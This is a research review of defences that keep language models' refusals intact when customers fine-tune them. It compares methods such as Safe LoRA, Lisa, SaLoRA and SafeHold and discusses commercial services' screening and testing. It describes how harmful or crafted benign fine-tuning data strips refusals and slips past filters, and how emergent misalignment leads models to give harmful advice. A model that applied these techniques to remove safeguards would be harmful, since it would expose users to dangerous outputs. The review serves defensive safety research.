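Many of the defence experiments also train models to give one-word answers, by classifying film reviews or news topics, so their harm figures could contain the same error. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, to catch incoherent responses. They also suggest rewriting harmful requests in the format of the customer's task. For example, a model that responds only with letters might still choose the harmful option in a multiple-choice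 question.

Different judges and prompt sets sometimes gave conflicting results. For the smallest Llama model trained on Alpaca, the harm rate fell between the first and last epochs while the compliance rate rose. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was much safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on the most clearly harmful BeaverTails prompts.

The next table shows their results for Safe LoRA on the two tasks with longer answers. Each cell gives task accuracy, then the harm rate measured with Llama Guard 3. The figures for LoRA and Safe LoRA come from the most accurate version of each.

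| Model and data | Before | LoRA | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 9.7% / 9.4% | 35.8% / 11.2% | 32.7% / 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 45.9% / 5.1% | 68.5% / 6.9% | 67.8% / 3.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 57.7% / 27.0% | 72.8% / 8.5% | 79.1% / 6.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 44.4% / 6.8% | 76.8% / 7.0% | 81.6% / 5.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Science10k | 26.1% / 9.4% | 55.4% / 10.8% | 47.4% / 8.3% |
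| Llama-3.1-8B, Science10k | 48.1% / 5.1% | 74.1% / 3.6% | 69.9% / 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, Science10k | 29.5% / 27.0% | 75.3% / 14.2% | 76.8% / 8.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, Science10k | 23.7% / 6.8% | 77.7% / 5.7% | 75.9% / 9.7% |

Safe LoRA made all four models safer on GSM8K but made both larger models less safe on Science10k. On BoolQ it made no real difference to two models and made the other two slightly less safe. Choosing the safest version instead of the most accurate one could greatly reduce accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, this choice lowered harm to 2.5% but also lowered accuracy to 49.7%, losing most of the gain from fine-tuning.

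Ordinary LoRA never raised harm by more than two points in this table, so there was little damage for Safe LoRA to prevent.

### Can better training settings prevent the damage?

Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that when fine-tuning on harmless data makes a model less safe, the cause is often poor training settings rather than an unavoidable trade-off. They trained Llama models on Dolly, Alpaca and ORCA. Choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps cut unsafe responses from 16% to about 5%, as measured by a keyword search, without hurting task performance.

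They also propose keeping an exponential moving average of the weights, which follows the trained weights slowly. If the average keeps 99% of its old value at each step, a weight that jumps from 0 to 1 moves the average only to 0.01 in one step. They report that averaging the weights preserved safety better than existing methods that need extra safety data.

Other experiments support the claim about settings. When Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Alpaca with a suitable learning rate, ASR rose by only about 3%. A higher rate removed more refusals but also made the model much less useful, so a customer would have little reason to choose that rate. Qi and colleagues found that learning-rate warm-up prevented most of the harm from fine-tuning on SAMSum.

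Training settings affect how much fine-tuning weakens a model's safety, even when the benign examples were chosen to weaken it. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that harm from such examples rose with the learning rate, reaching a plateau above 5 × 10⁻⁵. Harm was greatest with 50 to 100 examples and with batch sizes of 10 to 20.

Some harmless data directly teach a model to stop refusing. *Safety Offset Learning* describes inserting words into ordinary instructions to make the aligned model more likely to refuse, while keeping the original harmless responses. To fit these examples, the model has to suppress its refusals, and it then complies with harmful requests too. Training on ordinary harmless instructions did not have this effect. A lower learning rate might slow such training, but the data would still push the model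 towards compliance.

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives limits on how well a model can keep its safety while it gains ability. The limits depend partly on how similar the datasets are and how far their contexts overlap. These limits are compatible with Kwak and colleagues' findings, because a badly tuned run can fall far short of the best possible trade-off. For ordinary harmless data, the fairest baseline for a new defence is therefore a well-tuned run without any defence, and many published comparisons may use a weaker baseline.

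### Lisa, SaLoRA and Safe LoRA on small models

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a survey with original tests on models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. The table shows some of its results for Lisa and SaLoRA. Each cell gives the rate of harmful responses with ordinary fine-tuning, then with the defence. For SaLoRA, any response that was not a refusal counted as harmful.

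| Defence and data | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lisa, 2,000 film-review examples with 200 harmful ones mixed in | 89.0% → 78.5% | 90.0% → 77.5% |
| SaLoRA, 5,000 Alpaca examples | 5% → 1% | 1% → 1% |
| SaLoRA, 5,000 examples, 250 of them harmful | 96% → 84% | 94% → 88% |

With or without Lisa, the survey's models scored only 53% to 55% on the film reviews, and guessing between the two labels would score about 50%. The models had barely learned the task, so these scores are weak support for the survey's view that Lisa reduces harm without hurting the task. In the original *Lisa* experiments, accuracy was about 95%.

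After fine-tuning on clean data with ordinary LoRA, the Llama model refused more harmful requests than before, so SaLoRA had no damage to prevent. When 5% of the data was harmful, SaLoRA prevented little of the damage. This fits the GuardSpace paper, which also used harmful data and failed to reproduce SaLoRA's results.

The survey tested Safe LoRA on adapters with a backdoor. In one test, Safe LoRA lowered the Llama model's ASR only from 80% to 70%. In another, the attacker had put the whole backdoor in the feed-forward layers, and ASR fell by at most four percentage points on either model. Li and colleagues suggest that the weight difference contains a safety signal mainly in the attention layers, which would give Safe LoRA little signal to use in other layers.

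They conclude that a defence's success depends heavily on the training settings and on whether the model was aligned to begin with. They recommend designing defences for the worst case across many settings instead of tuning them for one.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to harmless questions. In emergent misalignment, bad behaviour spreads from the training data to unrelated topics, so a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm when asked an everyday lifestyle question. Preserving refusals would not solve this, because the model should answer such questions.

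Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested several defences in the same set-up in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). They used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its 32-billion-parameter version on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, one dataset at a time. GPT-4o mini scored the models' answers to 24 general questions. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent, which avoids the problem with one-letter responses.

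They compared these defences:

- A KL penalty on the customer's data.
- LDIFS, which penalises changes in the hidden states at every fifth layer.
- A persona vector, which adds an "evil" direction to the hidden states during training only. The direction already supplies the bad behaviour, so training has less reason to build it into the weights.
- Inoculation prompting, with the system prompt "You are an evil, malicious assistant."
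- Interleaving, which adds ordinary helpful examples equal to 5% of the customer's data.

They also developed a version of interleaving that selects the examples. It scores each example by how much higher its loss is under deliberately misaligned models than under the aligned model, divided by the aligned model's loss. An example with a loss of 1.5 under the misaligned models and 0.5 under the aligned model scores (1.5 − 0.5)/0.5 = 2, while one with losses of 2.5 and 2.0 scores 0.25. The provider adds the examples with the highest scores.

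The table gives the percentage of misaligned and incoherent answers to the general questions, averaged over the four datasets. The last column comes from a separate harmless task, arithmetic in which the operator symbols have swapped meanings.

| Defence | Misaligned, 7B | Misaligned, 32B | Incoherent, 7B | Accuracy, swapped arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 30.3 | 18.1 | 37.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
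| LDIFS | 18.8 | not reported | 17.8 | 37.7 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 39.2 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 4.5 | 14.0 | 38.4 |
| Random interleaving | 2.2 | 5.2 | 18.5 | 38.2 |
| Selected interleaving | 1.0 | 4.5 | 13.4 | 38.5 |

The KL penalty was an effective defence but stopped the model from learning the swapped arithmetic. It did not harm performance on Faroese questions, where the model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. The penalty may hinder learning most when the right answer contradicts what the aligned model has learned. LDIFS changed neither safety nor learning, so it may have been too weak at the strengths tested.

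The persona vector prevented the most misalignment but greatly reduced accuracy in a test with reinforcement learning. When Kaczér and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a smaller Qwen model school mathematics, accuracy was 90.7% without a defence, 38.3% with the vector at the same strength and 91.3% with random interleaving.

The paper recommends selected interleaving, partly because the model can still learn the narrow behaviour in the customer's data. This is a questionable advantage when that behaviour is harmful. A model trained on bad medical advice with selected interleaving still gave misaligned answers to 52% of medical questions, about the same as with no defence. The figure was 36% with the KL penalty and 30% with the persona vector.

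None of these tests measured whether the models still refused harmful requests. Kaczér and colleagues removed refusals from the selected examples because including them made the model less coherent. The defences might therefore rank differently on preserving refusals.

### Refusing to write malicious code

In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) compared six defences on five models that can write code and have 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model for two epochs on 300 harmful examples, mostly unrelated to code. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this general data weakened refusals of malicious code requests more than harmful examples about code did.

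The researchers' own defence, SafeHold, uses eight harmful prompts and one fixed refusal. At every update, a penalty keeps the probabilities of the first response token close to the aligned model's, and a second term trains the model on the whole refusal. The other defences included SBR, which limits changes to the hidden states near the output, as Safety Anchor does, and BAR, which trains a separate refusal module and adds it after fine-tuning.

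The table shows averages over the five models. ASR is measured on three sets of requests for malicious code, and HumanEval measures how often the model solves ordinary programming problems.

| Defence | ASR | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model, no fine-tuning | 52.0% | 42.0% |
| None | 95.1% | 38.2% |
| Vaccine | 93.9% | 35.1% |
| SafeMERGE | 82.8% | 34.5% |
| SBR | 73.1% | 36.8% |
| BAR | 49.8% | 33.4% |
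| Lisa | 47.4% | 34.8% |
| SafeHold | 23.1% | 48.4% |

SafeHold also had the lowest over-refusal, refusing 2.7% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 5.5% for BAR and about 11% for Lisa.

SafeHold's two parts, a first-token penalty and refusal training, worked much better together than either did alone. ASR was 71.9% with only the penalty and 43.3% with only refusal training. When Tian and colleagues kept the penalty but trained on only the first token of the refusal, ASR was 61.7%.

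Tian and colleagues also examined a Qwen model after harmful fine-tuning on code, using 32 requests for which it assigned a probability of at least 0.9 to a refusal opening. For 22 of them, the model started to refuse and then produced harmful content. Protecting only the opening of a refusal may therefore not be enough, and Safety Anchor and GuardSpace both rely on the rest of the refusal following from its opening.

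SafeHold's lead may be smaller in practice, because its results depend heavily on the weight given to refusal training. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the attack success rate was 34.8% at the default weight, 69.7% at half that weight and 59.2% at double. The default was best for all five models, but a provider without these test results might not find the right value.

Some of the figures are also hard to explain. The undefended models complied with 95% of the malicious requests yet refused 59% of the harmless XSTest prompts. SafeHold made the models better at programming than they were originally, although the training data did not teach ordinary programming.

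### Direct comparisons

Most direct comparisons come from researchers testing their own defence against older ones, and the new defence usually wins. Neither Vishnubhotla and colleagues nor Li and colleagues, who wrote a survey, included a defence of their own in the tests listed here, and their results are among the least favourable.

| Source | Defences compared | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
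| Hsu and colleagues | Safe LoRA, safety examples, secret prompt | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Safe LoRA far ahead on Alpaca, but similar to ten safety examples on smaller datasets |
| Yi and colleagues | SafeGrad, plain mixing, Lisa | Gemma-3-4B-IT | Harmful scores of 4.2, 37.5 and 44.5 with 25% harmful data |
| Hu and colleagues | Bayesian Data Scheduler, Lisa | Llama-2-7B | Harmful scores below 2 and of 39.1 with 20% harmful data |
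| Wang, Shi and colleagues | PACT, constraint by token position | Qwen2.5-7B, two Llama models, Gemma-2-9B | PACT safer in all six tests |
| Lu and colleagues | Safety Anchor, constraint by token position | Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful scores of 5 to 6 and 21 to 30 with 10% harmful data |
| Yang and colleagues | AsFT, Safe LoRA | Llama-2-7B-Chat | AsFT safer on all four tasks |
| The SaLoRA paper | SaLoRA, Safe LoRA | Three Llama models, Mistral-7B | SaLoRA safer on all four models after harmless training |
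| Marchenko Breneur and colleagues | CSULoRA, Safe LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B | CSULoRA far safer on Llama, slightly safer on Gemma |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Safe LoRA, ordinary LoRA | Two Llama and two Qwen3 models | Safe LoRA safer on GSM8K, mixed on Science10k, no safer on BoolQ |
| Li and colleagues | Lisa and SaLoRA, each against ordinary fine-tuning | Llama and Qwen3 models, 1 to 4 billion parameters | Harm still at 78% or more with harmful data |
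| Kaczér and colleagues | KL penalty, LDIFS, persona vector, inoculation, interleaving | Qwen2.5-7B and 32B | Persona vector prevented most emergent misalignment; selected interleaving had fewer side effects on learning |
| Tian and colleagues | SafeHold, Lisa, BAR, SBR, SafeMERGE, Vaccine | Five models that write code | ASR of 23% with SafeHold and 47% with Lisa, the next best |

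## What must a provider know and control for these defences to work?

In most experiments so far, the same researchers chose the data, ran the training and tested the result. In a commercial service, the customer supplies the data and may choose some training settings, while the provider runs the job and usually serves the finished model. The defences a provider can use depend on this division of work and on whether the customer wants the model to keep its refusals.

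### Careless and deliberate users

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they can do and what they want. In the threat model in Huang and colleagues' survey, the customer can put anything in the training data but cannot control the training method or its settings. The provider controls the method and settings, and may filter or change the data.

The customer may be careless or malicious. A careless customer uploads harmful material without noticing it, or has no means of checking for it. In their survey, Huang and colleagues consider this the more common case. A malicious customer wants to remove the refusals. The survey's main example is a customer that trains the model to misbehave and draws harmful answers out of it so that it can blame the provider, which may be legally liable because the answers came from its server. A customer that only wants the harmful answers is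 at least as plausible.

Careless customers are easier to defend against because they don't adapt. A deliberate attacker can test the finished model, change the data and pay for another run. In most of the experiments on harmful fine-tuning, researchers mixed a fixed set of harmful examples into ordinary data without tailoring them to the defence, so the results apply better to careless customers than to deliberate attackers.

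Lyu and colleagues, who proposed training without a safety prompt and adding one when the model is used (PTST), assume a different attacker. In their setting, the model's owner is well-meaning, and the attacker is a member of the public who can send requests but cannot see the weights or choose the template. PTST therefore protects a careless owner from malicious users but was not designed to stop a malicious owner.

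### What each family of defence needs

In this table, "base weights" means the weights of the unaligned version of the model.

| Defence | Safety examples | Other harmful data | Base weights | Control of the loss | Control of the prompt in use | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in safety examples | Hundreds or more | None | No | No | No | Slightly more training |
| Lisa, SafeGrad, Bayesian Data Scheduler | About 100 in some tests | None | No | Yes, and of the update steps | No | 8% more time for Lisa; almost four times the memory over time for SafeGrad |
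| PTST | None | None | No | No | Yes | A longer prompt for every request |
| Secret prompt | 11 | None | No | No | Yes | 150 more tokens for every request |
| Constraint on the first tokens | None | None | No | Yes | No | One run of the aligned model over the training data |
| Constraint on refusal words | None | Harmful questions, for PACT | For PACT | Yes | No | 1.3 to 1.6 times the training time |
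| Constraint on hidden states | Optional | Harmful prompts, from one to several hundred | No | Yes | No | 7% more time for Safety Anchor; 4 to 16 extra epochs for ProCon |
| Safe LoRA, AsFT, CSULoRA | None | None | Yes | For AsFT | No | Very little for Safe LoRA; 7.5% more time for AsFT |
| SaLoRA, GuardSpace, CWAC | About 300, for SaLoRA | Harmful prompts, for GuardSpace and CWAC | No | For CWAC; the others change the adapter | No | 7 to 24 minutes of preparation, plus 6.5 hours for CWAC's autoencoder |

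For the column on other harmful data, the methods in the table need only a set of harmful questions, so a provider does not have to write or store working instructions for causing harm. Huang and colleagues say that researchers generally assume the provider has harmful answers to the questions as well.

Methods with no entry in either data column still need harmful requests for testing. A provider must set β for the constrained loss, the threshold for Safe LoRA and λ for AsFT, and can choose these values sensibly only by measuring how often the model still refuses harmful requests. SafeHold is sensitive to the weight given to refusal training, which shows how much such settings can matter.

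A company that developed the model already has the base weights, but one that hosts or downloads someone else's model can use these methods only if the developer also released the unaligned version. Apart from this requirement, Safe LoRA and CSULoRA are the easiest to apply, because they need only the finished adapter and don't change the training run.

The provider must repeat some work for every customer, such as paraphrasing safety examples or computing SaLoRA's starting values. The two prompt-based methods add almost no computation to training but slightly more to every later request.

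### Services that run the job themselves

A service that takes a customer's data file and handles both training and serving can enforce every family of defences in the table, as long as it has the base weights for the methods that need them. It can add safety examples, change the loss, restrict the adapter and put its own text in front of every request without the customer's cooperation or knowledge.

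However, real services give customers more control than the survey's threat model does. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, customers can set the number of epochs, the adapter size and a learning-rate multiplier. These settings strongly affect how much damage fine-tuning does, even with a defence such as CWAC. A provider should therefore test its defence at the most damaging settings it offers, or offer a narrower range.

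Services also offer more than supervised fine-tuning. Amazon Web Services' *Customize your model to improve its performance for your use case* lists reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies prompts and a function that scores the model's own responses. A loss defined on the customer's example responses, such as the constrained loss, would need to be adapted because the customer doesn't supply any. A defence that works for supervised fine-tuning may also have serious side effects under reinforcement learning, as the persona vector did.

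### What the commercial services disclose

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. Under the schedule in its *Deprecations* notice, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027 and use their existing fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models. OpenAI does not cite safety as a reason for the closure in the notice. It also scheduled its fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo models to shut down on 23 October 2026, so researchers can probably no longer repeat the experiments on that model.

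Google and Amazon still offer fine-tuning. Google's instructions use Gemini 3.5 Flash as an example. Amazon offers it through Bedrock, its service for using and customising models from several developers. The models listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* include several of Amazon's Nova models, seven Llama models and one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024.

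Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, gives the clearest account of how it screens training data. It checks the data automatically, and the fine-tuning job fails if harmful content exceeds a set severity. Microsoft then tells the customer which types of harm it found, such as violence or self-harm, and doesn't charge for the job. On Bedrock, automated tests can flag a job as potentially inconsistent with Anthropic's terms, according to an error message in AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues*, but AWS does not give the criteria. Google's instructions for creating a job don't mention screening.

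**Testing the finished model.** OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories of harm, including hate, illicit advice and instructions for self-harm, that the company tests each model for after training. If too many responses fail in any one category, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which categories failed. The page does not give the pass threshold for each category or describe the test prompts. Microsoft also tests the model for harmful responses before it can be deployed. Google offers an optional evaluation, but the customer chooses the measures, and the example in its instructions is fluency.

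These tests have an advantage over screening because they can catch lost refusals whatever the cause, including harmless data. But they may miss refusals that disappear only under certain prompts, as in Lyu and colleagues' template experiments. A test alone can also only reject a bad model, whereas a provider that combined it with one of the defences here could retrain with stronger protection instead of turning an honest customer away.

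Neither OpenAI's guide nor Google's instructions describe a defence that protects refusals during training, though the companies may use one without disclosing it. In *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), Anthropic says that its technique preserves the Claude 3 models' low risk of harmful outputs, but it does not name the technique or give any measurements.

The only recognisable defence in these documents is in Nova Forge, Amazon's service for more extensive customisation of its Nova models. According to AWS's *Supervised Fine-Tuning*, customers can mix their own data with some of Nova's original training data, including a "responsible AI" category about safety. This is close to mixing in safety examples, although AWS does not say how many of the examples in that category are refusals.

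The amount of safety data is small by default. In one sample recipe, half the mix is customer data and half is Amazon's, and the responsible AI category makes up 1% of Amazon's half. That is one responsible AI item for every 100 customer items, whereas Bianchi and colleagues needed 2.5 to 5 safety examples per 100 instructions. Smaller shares can sometimes be enough. VLGuard's 0.3% was enough for a model that takes images.

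Many customers will not use this data to preserve refusals. AWS advises those who care only about their own task to start from the fully aligned model and leave out Amazon's data. It advises those who also want good general performance to mix the data in, but to start from an earlier version of the model that has had no safety training. The safety data then has to teach the model to refuse, as in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*.

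The sample recipes' learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and warm-up of 10 or 15 steps may help the first group. In earlier experiments, both a low learning rate and a short warm-up prevented much of the damage from harmless data. AWS does not present these settings as safety measures. It says it uses a "robust adaptation method" to limit changes to the model's protections, but does not explain the method.

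Amazon also relies on controls outside the weights. It moderates Nova's responses by default, though approved customers can relax some of these controls. It provides safety benchmarks that customers can run, and makes customers responsible for testing their own applications. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks on the inputs and outputs of models on Bedrock. Such controls can stop a harmful answer from a model that has lost its refusals, but only while the model stays on Amazon's servers.

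### Why screening the data is not enough

Screening has the advantage of requiring no change to the training run, but even a good filter makes too many mistakes. Huang and colleagues report that one moderation model missed 7.71% of harmful items and flagged 3.64% of harmless ones.

Suppose a customer uploads 10,000 examples, of which 500 are harmful. At those rates, the filter catches 461 of the harmful examples. It also flags 346 harmless ones, so about 43% of what it removes is harmless. The 39 harmful examples it misses are only 0.4% of the data, and whether they do damage depends on the training settings. Qi and colleagues needed only ten harmful examples to break Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety training, but those ten were the entire dataset.

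Rejecting every file that contains a flagged example would turn away nearly everyone. If the errors are independent, a harmless file of 100 examples has a 2.5% chance of passing (0.9636¹⁰⁰ = 0.025). In practice, a provider has to accept files with some flagged examples or raise the threshold for flagging an example, and either choice lets more harmful data through.

False alarms most affect customers whose work involves harmful text. Anthropic demonstrated fine-tuning on Claude 3 Haiku by training it to moderate online comments, identifying insults, threats and explicit content. The training data for that task must include such comments. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complains that the company rejected a clean file as unsafe without explaining why. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the file was clean, but an honest customer who gets no explanation has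 little idea what to change.

Screening also cannot catch data that weakens refusals without containing harmful text, such as Alpaca and the "obedient agent" examples, and an attacker can design harmful data to pass it. Screening is therefore most useful against customers who carelessly submit plainly harmful material, and a provider still needs to defend the model during training and test it afterwards.

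### Services that let customers write the training loop

Some services rent out the hardware and leave most decisions to the customer. Thinking Machines Lab described its Tinker service this way in 2025: the customer writes the training loop and chooses the data and the loss, while the company runs the computation. Tinker fine-tunes open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen by training LoRA adapters rather than the full weights.

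The customer can even keep the loss function private. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Custom Loss Functions*, each training step with a custom loss has four parts:

1. The server computes the log probabilities of the chosen tokens in the customer's examples and returns them.
2. The customer's computer calculates the loss from these numbers.
3. It then calculates how much the loss would change with each log probability, and sends these derivatives to the server.
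4. The server multiplies each log probability by its derivative, adds up the products and uses the gradient of this sum to update the adapter.

This takes 1.5 times as much computation as a built-in loss and up to three times as long. Fireworks AI's *Loss Functions* describes a similar option on another service.

A willing customer could use this interface for constrained fine-tuning. The method multiplies each token's ordinary gradient by a weight w, so the derivative the customer sends back is −w. For the token whose probability had risen from 0.001 to 0.1, it would be −0.18 instead of the usual −1. The customer also needs the aligned model's log probabilities for the same tokens, which they can get in one run before training starts. PACT's penalty on 50 tokens might also work, since the server can return log probabilities for several candidate tokens at one position.

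Methods that constrain hidden states do not work here, because the customer's function receives only log probabilities. Safety Token Regularization needs raw logits, so it would have to be adapted. Customers can add safety examples without special support. They can also use Safe LoRA to correct a finished adapter if they can download the adapter and the base weights are public.

The service itself can enforce much less. It cannot require a particular loss, because the loss function stays on the customer's computer. It could add its own safety examples, but the customer decides how long to train and could outweigh them. Screening is also less informative, because an example's effect depends on the hidden loss. The most promising option is to restrict the adapter, as SaLoRA and GuardSpace do, because the server makes every update whatever loss the customer chooses. Nobody has tested these methods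 against a customer who controls the whole training loop.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use*, revised in January 2026, permits the company to monitor how customers use the service but does not require it to. Customers are responsible for their datasets and must follow an acceptable use policy. The terms do not promise any screening, safety test or defence. They also allow customers to download the weights of certain open models, including their own modified versions. Once a customer does so, the company loses any control it had over the prompt.

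Even a perfectly enforced defence would achieve less on Tinker than on a service for closed models, because an attacker who cannot remove a Llama model's refusals on Tinker can download the same model and train it elsewhere. Enforcement would mainly make attacks harder on the largest models, such as the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that Tinker supports, since few people have the hardware to train them.

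### Downloaded weights

Nobody can enforce a fine-tuning defence on weights that someone else has downloaded. The user controls the data, the loss, the adapter and the prompt, and can leave out any protection or remove it with later training. Protection added during alignment is included in the downloaded weights, but so far it has not held up well against attackers who tune their training settings.

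Once a provider releases a model's weights, its remaining control is the licence. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, updated in July 2026, covers weights the lab releases and forbids users from disabling or removing built-in measures to produce prohibited content. This gives a careful company a reason to comply, but it doesn't technically prevent anyone from removing the measures.

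A willing user, by contrast, can use nearly every defence in the table. The main obstacles are not knowing that harmless data can weaken refusals and lacking suitable safety data. In its guidance for developers who tune models themselves, Google recommends that most start from an instruction-tuned version, which has already had basic safety tuning. It adds that supervised tuning for safety needs examples of risky inputs paired with the desired safe outputs.

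A company that fine-tunes downloaded weights and serves the model to the public becomes a provider itself. It can add a safety prompt to every request, keep a secret prompt hidden and moderate the responses, which is the situation Lyu and colleagues assume. It loses those controls if it publishes the fine-tuned weights.

In a policy brief, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) argues that closed models with a fine-tuning interface are much closer to open models in risk than people in the policy debate assume. The institute is right about what fine-tuning can do to the weights, but a provider that keeps the weights can still refuse to deploy a model that fails its tests, moderate its answers and withdraw it later. The provider can do none of this once others have downloaded the weights.
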